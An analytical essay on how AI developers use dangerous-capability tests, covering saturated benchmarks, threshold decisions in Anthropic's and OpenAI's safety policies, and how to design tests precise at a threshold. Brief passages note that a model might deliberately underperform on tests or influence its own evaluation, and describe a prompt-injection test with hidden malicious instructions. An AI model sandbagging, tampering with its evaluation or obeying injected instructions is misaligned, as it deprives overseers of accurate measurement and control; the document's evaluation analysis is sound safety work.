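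Results for Mythos 5.2 in November were similar. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic says that no team's report in trials of this kind has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. A test of speed alone would therefore have made the model look much closer to CB-2.

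### How Anthropic ran out of tests for AI research

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI research, because models that speed up the development of better models could set off a feedback loop. At the start of 2026, the relevant threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic tested for this with a set of programming and machine-learning tasks. A model that failed them lacked this ability, but a model could pass them and still be unable to do the job.

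One task was to speed up low-level code. A 300-fold speedup represented about 40 hours of expert work. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard software around it and 427-fold with an experimental setup. On a set of small research projects, it scored 0.612, and Anthropic could confidently rule the ability out only for scores below 0.6. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that most of these tests were saturated and probably had no further use. It said it was in a "gray zone" where it could not easily rule the ability out.

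Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether three months of work on the software around Opus 4.6 could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the five in the last two groups and reported that all of them had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

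METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The most pessimistic answer was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, and one of those five never directly answered the question. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months of public use without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

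The survey may also have been poor at detecting progress. In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about the much stronger Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. That is five of 18, compared with five of 16 initially for Opus 4.6. The samples were small and the questions differed slightly, but the results showed no sign of a large improvement.

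By then Anthropic had also changed the threshold. Under the new policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress, for example by fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic ran some of the old tasks on Mythos Preview for comparison, but didn't use the results in its decision. Anthropic had stopped running those tasks by Mythos 5.1.

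### Measuring acceleration instead

Anthropic had no useful task tests, so it needed another way to tell whether AI was accelerating progress. It built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from hundreds of benchmarks, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. If the index isn't rising faster than before, AI probably isn't accelerating progress.

For Mythos Preview, the index's recent growth was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. The index could no longer rule out a doubling, so the company had to argue that AI had not caused the increase. In interviews, its researchers said they had made the key advances without much help from the models available at the time. Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the overall pace of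 progress, because research also depends on computing power. The interviews are the most direct evidence, but outsiders can't check them because the details are confidential.

The index also becomes less precise as models improve. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview well, and the estimates for later models are similarly uncertain:

| Model | Index | 95% interval | Points below the estimate | Points above the estimate |
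|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 3.8 | 7.0 |

All three intervals extend nearly twice as far above the estimate as below it. A shortage of hard benchmarks would produce this pattern. Anthropic calculates the intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. When a refit leaves out the hardest ones, the rest do little to limit how high the strongest models' estimates can go. The lower-bound problem can therefore affect even an index with no maximum score.

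In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 assessment, Mowshowitz equates 1.5 points on the index with about a month of progress. At that rate, the interval for Mythos 5.1 spans about seven months and extends nearly five months above the estimate. Comparisons between Anthropic's models may be more precise than this interval suggests, because leaving out a benchmark often shifts several models in the same direction.

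Anthropic has one test, CoBench, on which its models can still improve. It gives a model access to the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date, and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that, and slightly below Opus 5. Its failures provide evidence of an upper bound on its abilities, which the old tasks could no longer do.

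METR's outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 also relied on the model's failures. The model did very well at training a small language model on a limited budget, a task with a clear score and plenty of feedback, but it remained below expert level in open-ended research and in judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

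In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests were saturated and it saw early signs of possible acceleration. It withheld many of its measures of acceleration from the public version and acknowledged that these measures lag behind events. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 had not changed this assessment.

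In November, Anthropic reached the same verdict on the threshold for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz objected, pointing out that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The threshold is a sustained doubling caused by AI, and 1.9 is too close to 2 to show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

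The system cards for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out two months apart, and Anthropic ran both models on several cybersecurity tests. The results show how the same improvement looked on a saturated test and on tests where scores had more room to rise.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, security puzzles | About 100%, with 30 attempts at each puzzle | 100%, on single attempts |
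| CyberGym, reproducing known flaws in real software | 67% | 83% |
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Complete takeovers of open-source programs, from about 7,000 starting points | 0 | 10 |

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have almost the same reported Cybench scores, but they were scored differently. Opus 4.6 got credit for a puzzle if any of its 30 attempts succeeded, so a model that succeeded on only one attempt in ten would score about 96%. Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 puzzles in all ten attempts. The change in scoring therefore hides some improvement, though single-attempt scores would also have been capped at 100%.

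The results of the exploit tests were very different. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report the Firefox and open-source results and say that Opus 4.6 had a near-zero success rate at developing exploits on its own. A month later, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, called Mythos Preview's ability a step-change. They were most worried by its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one.

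The size of the improvement is harder to establish than its existence. On CyberGym, the gain was about 0.9 logits. The standard version of the Firefox test has 250 attempts, and if the 181 successes came from those, the success rate was 72%, roughly six logits above Opus 4.6's. But Opus 4.6 scored so close to zero that the test measured its ability poorly, as tests also do near the ceiling. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes also relied on the same two flaws. It could exploit four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably. The 181 successes therefore reflect a large gain in reliability rather than a ninetyfold increase in the range of flaws the model could exploit.

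The biology results fit the same pattern, though the contrast is smaller. On the two long-form virology tasks, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, up from 0.79 and 0.91 for Opus 4.6. The first of these gains crossed Anthropic's cut score of 0.80. In a trial where biologists wrote a laboratory protocol with a model's help, the average number of critical errors, out of a possible 18, fell from 6.6 with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview, a reduction of about a third on a measure that still had room to improve.

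In February, Anthropic warned that its cybersecurity tests were saturated and could no longer track progress. A developer using Cybench as its threshold test would have seen Opus 4.6 pass but learned nothing about how much more dangerous the next model would be. In April, Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview, largely because of the model's cybersecurity abilities, although Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this.

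### Whether a yes-or-no decision needs more than the cut score

If every model over a threshold gets the same safeguards, a model barely over it and one far beyond it call for the same decision. For that decision, a test needs to be precise only around the cut score. Anthropic's practice partly reflects this, since it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold once it has the necessary protections in place.

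But developers also make decisions that depend on how far past the threshold a model is. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 stronger safeguards than Opus 5, although it judged that neither model had crossed CB-2. It could not have justified the difference with a test that only showed whether models had reached CB-1.

How strong a safeguard needs to be can also depend on how far a model is past the threshold. Suppose two models are both past it, and a filter blocks 99% of attempts to misuse the first. If each attempt that gets through is ten times as likely to end in a successful attack with the second model, the filter has to block 99.9% of attempts to keep the danger the same. A filter that is adequate for the first model may therefore be too weak for the second.

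The objection therefore holds for a developer with one threshold and one fixed set of safeguards. A developer with a second threshold also needs time to prepare for it, and finding that a model has crossed the first doesn't show how much time is left.

### Whether earlier models limit the next one

A developer can also estimate an upper bound on a new model's capability without a test, by assuming that it improves on the previous model by about the usual amount. If the previous model was far from the next threshold, a typical improvement won't reach it. This is reasonable evidence, and Anthropic uses it. Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are within 2.6 points of each other on Anthropic's index, and it considers the latest improvement consistent with the long-term trend.

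This works only if the developer knows how able the previous model was. If that model was also near the ceiling, the last reliable measurement may be several releases old. In the invented series, the last good measurement might be of the fourth model, which scores 85. Assuming one logit of improvement per release, the developer expects the seventh model to be three logits better and to score 95. If one of the steps in between were three times the usual size, the seventh model would score 96, and the developer would probably not notice. Measurements of real models have the same weakness. For example, METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours.

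The size of the steps can also change. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI cybersecurity capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. It was unclear whether their results marked a new trend or a single jump.

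Anthropic now thinks that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump in its models' abilities, after which progress returned to its earlier pace from a higher starting point. If so, assuming steady progress gave good forecasts before and after Mythos Preview, but failed for the release where forecasts mattered most. A history of steady progress makes a large jump less likely, but doesn't rule one out.

A model can also improve slightly on a general index but greatly in the skill that a threshold concerns. The August Risk Report covers an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release. It was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, or about a month of progress, but Mowshowitz notes a big improvement on the test of whether models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and left out many general skills, so the index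 understated its ability. The AI-research threshold depends on the skills that Anthropic kept.

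## Ruling a capability out, ruling it in, and results that do neither

Developers use dangerous-capability tests to argue either that a model is safe to release because it lacks a skill the feared harm requires, or that it is dangerous because it has every skill the harm requires. A set of questions can often support the first argument but rarely the second. When models start to pass the test, the developer can no longer use it to make the first argument and usually can't use it to make the second, but still has to decide which safeguards to use.

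### Why failing a test is better evidence than passing it

The questions on the invented test are about why difficult experiments fail and how to rescue them. A model that can't answer them can't replace a specialist, whatever else it can do, so a model that scores 30 is well short of the threshold. A score of 92 shows only that the model has one of the skills a specialist needs. The team would also have to choose an agent, obtain materials, scale up production and release the weapon, and none of the 100 items covers those steps.

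*AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) quotes Anthropic's 2025 explanation for calling a set of exercises in breaking into software "effective rule-out evaluations". The company reasoned that models without these skills were unlikely to carry out attacks on their own or to help experts much. It said consistent success was probably only a minimum requirement, because real systems run more complex software, update quickly and resist repeated attempts.

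Some rough numbers show the difference. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability, and a model with that ability would pass the test 95% of the time. If a model without the ability would pass with probability q, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model which passes is dangerous:

P = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × q)

As models get better at answering questions, q rises:

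| Chance that a model without the ability passes | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 70% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 32% |
| 90% | 11% | 21% |

When q is 50%, failing the test cuts the estimated chance of danger by a factor of eight, while passing raises it by only about 60%. When q is 90%, nearly every new model passes, and a pass moves the estimate from 20% to 21%. The model looks barely more dangerous than it did before the test, but the developer can no longer use a failing score to argue that it is safe.

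### How far to trust a low score

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that even a low score can't rule a capability out. A test shows what a model did with particular prompts and tools, and someone else may get better results with different ones. Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw. With better tools from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

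Stein-Perlman collects similar cases from developers' own reports. Google DeepMind scored a model at about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated the result to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor, while METR had measured 0.51 for the older version. METR's score for the older version differed from Anthropic's by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two versions differed from each other, although Anthropic cautioned that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable.

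A low score is less reassuring when testing is weak, but it is still informative. In the middle row of the table, a dangerous model fails 5% of the time. If poor prompts and tools raised that to 30%, and nothing else changed, a model that failed would have a 13% chance of being dangerous instead of 2.4%, which is still below the initial 20%.

How much this matters also depends on who might use the ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers can in principle rule out a danger from human misuse if they are better than attackers at finding it. Testers have some advantages, such as being able to use versions of the model that don't refuse requests and to train it further on dangerous tasks. They lose those advantages if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A low score is therefore better evidence about what amateurs could do with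 the model than about what governments with large budgets and their own specialists could do. It is weaker still as evidence about what a model might do on its own, because the model might deliberately do badly on the test or use abilities that testers never found.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), meant mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that its models were over the threshold. According to Stein-Perlman, the company said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous capabilities but that Claude Sonnet 4 did not require the stricter safeguards.

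In February 2026, Anthropic explained why it had been making decisions like this. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it couldn't tell whether they had passed them, so it had put the safeguards in place as a precaution. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as an example. Because the models now passed most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to argue strongly that the risk was high.

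Anthropic had supported a large trial in a working laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous. Anthropic said this was partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. If time horizons double every 131 days, as METR estimates, the models tested in a trial that reports eight months after it starts will have less than a third of the time horizon of the newest ones.

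Trials of this kind also need a lot of people. Suppose 75 novices attempt a laboratory procedure with a model's help and 75 without it, and 5% of those without it would succeed. If the model doubles that rate to 10%, the difference between the groups will be statistically significant only about one time in five. Raising that to four times in five would take more than 400 people in each group. A trial that finds no significant difference may therefore have missed a real effect.

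The ambiguity also made the policy less useful for one of its original purposes. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. But a company that turns on safeguards because it isn't sure whether it has reached a threshold has little evidence to offer them. Anthropic gave this as one of three reasons for rewriting its policy that month. The others were a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the policy's highest requirements alone. For example, the research organization RAND had described its top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

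Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version of the policy dropped Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. They also describe a justification Anthropic gave for the change, which was that declaring a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very expensive protections or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. That incentive has the most influence when the evidence is ambiguous, because a reluctant developer can then sincerely settle on the more convenient reading without having to deny its own data.

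The new policy requires less of Anthropic when it declares that a model has reached a threshold, which should make it easier for the company to be candid. Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its biological and chemical thresholds, but much of what it once promised for higher levels is now a recommendation to the whole industry. In exchange, it publishes a risk report every three to six months that includes its reasons for going ahead.

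Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, partly because a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They came to see it more favorably, mainly because the risk reports and a new public list of safety goals make Anthropic more transparent. Losing the pause commitment worried them less than it worried others, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and partly because the old policy let it relax its protections if competitors lacked equivalent ones. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if Anthropic has significantly redacted the report and it covers a "highly capable" model.

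### OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI faced the same problem in cybersecurity that February, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework, but it couldn't rule this out, so it treated the model as High and applied the matching safeguards.

A year earlier, OpenAI had interpreted uncertain biology results the other way. It concluded that its o3 model was below the threshold, but didn't explain how it reached that conclusion. It reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices meaningfully with known biological threats. Of the four biology tests it published for o3, one was nearing saturation, and on the other three o3 matched or clearly beat the experts. Stein-Perlman argues that these results certainly didn't rule the danger out and may even have pointed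 to it.

OpenAI withheld the High label from o3 because it had not concluded that the model was dangerous, but applied it to GPT-5.3-Codex because it had not been able to show that the model was safe. The two decisions concern different kinds of danger, so they don't prove that OpenAI changed its general approach. A saturated test can't prove that a model is dangerous or that it is safe, so the label depends on whether the developer requires proof of danger to apply it or proof of safety to withhold it.

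### An inconclusive result on influence campaigns

In September 2026, Anthropic neither ruled out nor confirmed that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached Tier 2 of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. A Tier 2 model must be able to run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

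Anthropic tested for this by giving models a simulated set of social media platforms and the tools to create accounts, post and track results. Each model had to run a campaign lasting several weeks while the simulation banned accounts and limited how often they could post. In one scenario the aim was to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it was to inflame divisions within a country. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels. It reported the median score out of 32 at the hardest level, using versions of the models with reduced safety training:

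| Model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive for two reasons. First, the test appeared to be saturated, so it no longer clearly separated models near the threshold. Second, Claude simulated the campaign's targets, and a simulation can't show whether real people would come to trust a model or keep a new belief.

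The first reason is the weaker of the two. The test had just separated Mythos 5.1 from Mythos 5 by at least five points in both scenarios. Three weeks later it placed Anthropic's next model, Opus 5.5, above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1. The scores were spread out, although there was little room above the best one. Limited room at the top makes it hard to tell how far a model is past a threshold, but it casts doubt on whether the model has reached the threshold only if models somewhat below Tier 2 would also score close to 29.

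The second reason would hold at any score. Tier 2 is partly about effects on people, so no simulation result could establish that a model had reached it. A low score could have ruled Tier 2 out, because a model that can't keep a simulated campaign running is unlikely to manage a real one, but Mythos 5.1 scored too high for that. Real audiences might also be easier to manipulate than Claude's imitations of them, so the missing evidence could count for or against Tier 2.

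In biology, Anthropic was uncertain whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-1, so it treated the model as though it had. For influence campaigns, it left the classification open while it kept improving its safeguards and worked on a more realistic test. It also reported that the fully trained versions of the models refused to take part in either scenario. These refusals are useful evidence about the safeguards, but they don't show whether the underlying model has the ability.

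### Whether published results support the companies' conclusions

Stein-Perlman reviewed the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by mid-2025 and concluded that most of them didn't support the companies' claims. The main complaint was that developers reported high scores and declared their models safe without explaining their reasoning. OpenAI's Deep Research, for instance, solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI said its models didn't do well enough on such challenges to be dangerous, but didn't say what score would indicate danger. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests related to biological and other weapons, with no human scores for comparison.

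Anthropic's reports were also inconsistent. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said its LAB-Bench test was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out a danger. When it released the Claude 4 models, it said they were below the test's threshold, without mentioning its earlier judgment.

One reader replied to Stein-Perlman that very high cut scores might be reasonable. Current tests don't require a model to remember things over long periods or learn on the job, and an attacker would need both, so even an excellent score might mean little. The same reader noted that this is a problem for Anthropic, because if the tests are this uninformative, it is hard to see how they could show that Opus 4 might be dangerous and Sonnet 4 wasn't.

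Anthropic argues in its defense that the science of evaluation is too immature to give decisive answers. That is a good explanation for an uncertain verdict, but it doesn't address the critics' easiest request, which is for developers to say in advance what result would change their minds. A company can do that even if its tests are poor. The system card for Mythos 5.1 partly answers the broader complaint, because it gives specific reasons that readers can judge for calling the influence result inconclusive.

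Other critics are more concerned about who makes the judgment. In November 2026, Mowshowitz described Anthropic's threshold decisions as "a function of vibes". Staff gather a lot of data, the numbers go up a little with each model, and then the company decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks this process usually leads to good decisions, but doubts that it would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

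A developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that the new weapons threshold is strictly harder to reach, though the system card called the change a clarification. Mowshowitz also doubts that the lack of a world-leading virologist is the main obstacle to making such weapons, since a well-funded government might succeed with several less distinguished ones. Anthropic had good reason to revise the old wording, which, read literally, covered many existing models. But raising a threshold makes it easier to rule out a crossing, even with no new evidence about the model.

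Outside testing could make these decisions more credible. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who credits Anthropic for publishing so much but wants independent evaluators with real authority, including some with access to classified intelligence about biological threats. Wildeford was also alarmed that Anthropic, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. Anthropic had acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation this way.

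Outside testing has a narrower purpose. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to examine whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research. It wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit. METR said it wasn't checking whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold. Anthropic can draw on such work to reach its verdict, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that verdict.

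Better tests may not settle these disputes for long. One METR researcher, speaking personally in early 2026, expected that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models. The researcher also pointed out that anyone searching for reassuring tests is assuming that models aren't yet dangerous. If a model has the ability, an accurate test can't rule it out, so a developer that keeps looking for a test its models fail may be looking for an inaccurate test.

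### Acting too early and acting too late

When a test can't settle the question, the decision depends on the costs of being wrong. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, L the loss if a dangerous model goes without safeguards, f the share of that loss the safeguards would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having if

p × f × L > C

If the safeguards would prevent a loss 20 times their cost, the developer should use them whenever p is above 5%. In the first two rows of the earlier table, the choice depends on the test result, because a fail puts p below 5% and a pass puts it well above. In the last row, p is 11% after a fail and 21% after a pass, so the developer should use the safeguards in both cases and doesn't need the test to make this decision.

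If the safeguards would prevent a loss only three times their cost, they are worth adopting only when p is above 33%. A developer relying on the same worn-out test would then choose no safeguards, whatever the result. This may help explain why precaution was easier for Anthropic at ASL-3 than at higher levels. Anthropic could put the ASL-3 protections in place alone, at what it called reasonable cost, while the measures it had planned for higher levels might have been impossible without help from governments or competitors.

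Acting too early still has drawbacks, including for people who use the model for legitimate work. Anthropic expected the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5.1, the general release of Mythos 5.1, to keep blocking some harmless requests. The model's stricter biology safeguards also restrict research that could serve both good and bad purposes, though vetted scientists can apply for wider access.

Safeguards added as a precaution can also make models harder to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that they interfered with outside evaluators' tests of Claude Fable 5. The interface that most of the evaluators used returned a refusal when a question was flagged. In Anthropic's coding tool, the older Opus 4.8 answered flagged questions instead, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Evaluators had to choose between estimating what Fable 5 could do by itself and measuring what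 a customer would get.

Switching to an older model may have created a security problem. In one of Anthropic's tests, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the model read while writing code. Classifiers diverted about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was among those requests, and none was among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifiers diverted the requests that looked suspicious. Still, a safeguard against a different danger had sent the riskiest requests to a model that was more vulnerable to this kind of attack. An additional safeguard reduced the attackers' overall success rate from 57% to 13%.

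Many of these drawbacks are reversible. Anthropic adjusted Fable 5.1's safeguards to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, and it can loosen them further as it learns more. A developer that acts too late can tighten its filters, but it can't take back what an attacker has already learned or recover stolen weights. Barnett and Thiergart warn that training a model that might act against its developers' wishes, or using it inside the company, could itself be dangerous, so waiting until the release decision could be too late.

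The balance is different when the precaution is a long pause. A company that pauses alone loses ground to competitors, and Anthropic argues that this could leave less careful developers in the lead. The developer also bears most of the cost of a pause, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a weapon or a large cyberattack. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore demand stronger evidence of danger before pausing than the public would want it to.

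## Designing a test to be most precise at its threshold

A regulator that licenses nurses needs to know which candidates are good enough to practice, not how they rank. Psychometricians call an exam with this purpose a mastery test. They choose its questions to separate people just above the pass mark from people just below it, rather than to cover every level of difficulty as they would for a ranking exam. A question does this best when someone exactly at the pass mark has about an even chance of answering it correctly.

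The NCLEX, the licensing exam for nurses in the United States, adapts to each candidate. The software normally ends the exam once it has determined with 95% confidence whether the candidate's ability is above or below the pass mark, so borderline candidates answer more questions than those who are clearly above or below it.

Many licensing bodies set pass marks with the Angoff method. Specialists imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. The sum of those chances is the pass mark. An AI developer could ask its specialists to do the same for a model that is only just dangerous, which would tie the cut score to the capability threshold instead of to the scores of a particular group of experts. The estimates would be rough because the specialists, unlike examiners who have met many barely competent nurses, would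 be imagining a kind of model that nobody has knowingly tested.

### Two tests of 50 questions

Suppose a developer has decided what level of ability counts as dangerous and can write 50 test questions. If it writes questions that a model at that level would answer correctly half the time, the cut score is 25. It could instead write questions two logits easier, which are simpler to write and check. A model at the threshold would then answer 88% of them correctly, and the cut score would be 44.

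By the information formula, each question in the first test supplies 0.25 units of information about a model at the threshold, and each question in the second supplies 0.105. With 50 questions, the standard errors are

1/√(50 × 0.25) = 0.28 logits

1/√(50 × 0.105) = 0.44 logits

The developer would need about 119 of the easier questions to match the precision of 50 harder ones. The easier test would also misclassify models more often. A model half a logit below the threshold would reach the cut score by luck 5% of the time on the harder test and 17% of the time on the easier one. A model half a logit above the threshold would fall short 3% of the time on the harder test and 8% on the easier one.

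The first test is better only near the threshold. The table gives the standard error of ability, in logits, at three points, and adds a third test made of 25 questions of each kind:

| Model's ability | Questions centered on the threshold | Questions two logits easier | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two logits below the threshold | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| At the threshold | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
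| Two logits above the threshold | 0.44 | 1.06 | 0.57 |

The questions' difficulty only needs to be approximately right. If they are one logit too easy or too hard, the standard error at the threshold rises only from 0.28 to 0.32 logits. An error of three logits more than doubles it, to 0.67. Multiple-choice questions with a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly are most informative when their difficulty is about 0.3 logits below the threshold, because lucky guesses make hard questions less informative.

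The invented test of 100 questions is about three logits too easy for its purpose. The specialists answer 92 of the 96 sound questions correctly, so the standard error for a model with their ability is 0.51 logits. Replacing those 96 questions with ones that specialists get right half the time would reduce the standard error to 0.20 logits.

Concentrating questions at one level of difficulty suits a developer that must make a yes-or-no decision. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall assessments of risk. A developer that wants to know how dangerous a model is, as well as whether it crosses a threshold, has more use for questions of varied difficulty.

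Few developers have tests centered on their thresholds. Google DeepMind designed its tests to trigger before the point where radical action would be justified. In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, the speaker said the tests were "definitely not at the threshold" for such action, and that tests at that level still needed work.

### Warning before the threshold

An early-warning score is a cut score that a developer sets below the level of concern. Anthropic has called its version a "yellow line". Once a model crosses it, the company can no longer rule out that the model has a dangerous capability. The "red line" is the dangerous capability itself.

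One yellow line, for models that might act on their own, used five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model crossed the line if it passed at least half of them. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in any one of ten attempts. That rule makes the warning come early, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts at a task has an even chance of passing it. But with only five tasks, each is worth 20 percentage points, so the timing of the warning depends heavily on which tasks Anthropic chose.

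Outside readers also disagreed about what the 50% score meant. The main text of Anthropic's 2023 policy seemed to define the threshold by that score, while an appendix described the five tasks as placeholders. If a company isn't clear about whether a score is the warning or the threshold, no one can tell whether carrying on past that score breaks a commitment.

Under the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google planned to test its models each time their effective compute (training compute combined with improvements in algorithms and data) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Google wanted to be confident that a model would pass its warning tests before coming within one such interval of a dangerous level, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. If a model passed them before the safeguards were ready, Google would put further development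 or deployment on hold, or use more precise tests to make sure that the model was still below the level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since superseded, called for full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements such as fine-tuning and better prompting. It also asked testers to allow for what someone might do with a model in the months after a test, including fine-tuning stolen weights. If a model was just below a threshold, a senior officer could limit the next round of training to less than the usual fourfold increase. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes an earlier schedule, under which the company also tested models partway through training if they had reached the fourfold increase.

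A margin in effective compute is convenient because a developer can track it during training, but how much warning it gives depends on how fast effective compute is growing. A sixfold margin lasts about nine months if effective compute grows tenfold in a year, but less than five months if it grows a hundredfold.

For AI research, Anthropic used an easier capability as a warning. Its 2025 policy treated a model as safely below both research thresholds if it couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Once a model could do them, Anthropic would begin testing for the thresholds themselves and aim to have stronger security in place or nearly ready.

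How much notice this gave depended on how much more a model that can do such tasks must improve before it can replace a researcher, which nobody knew. At METR's rate of one doubling in task length every 131 days, a model that can do eight-hour tasks would need about ten months to reach 40-hour tasks and 19 months to reach tasks that take a month of full-time work. Either length could be a reasonable guess at what a model must handle to do a junior researcher's job, and the longer one leaves nine more months to prepare.

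### How wide the margin has to be

A margin has to cover the time it takes to prepare safeguards, the time between tests and the error in the test. If models gain r logits a month, safeguards take T months, tests are D months apart, and the developer wants only a 5% chance that bad luck hides a crossing, the margin is roughly

margin = r × (T + D) + 1.64 × standard error

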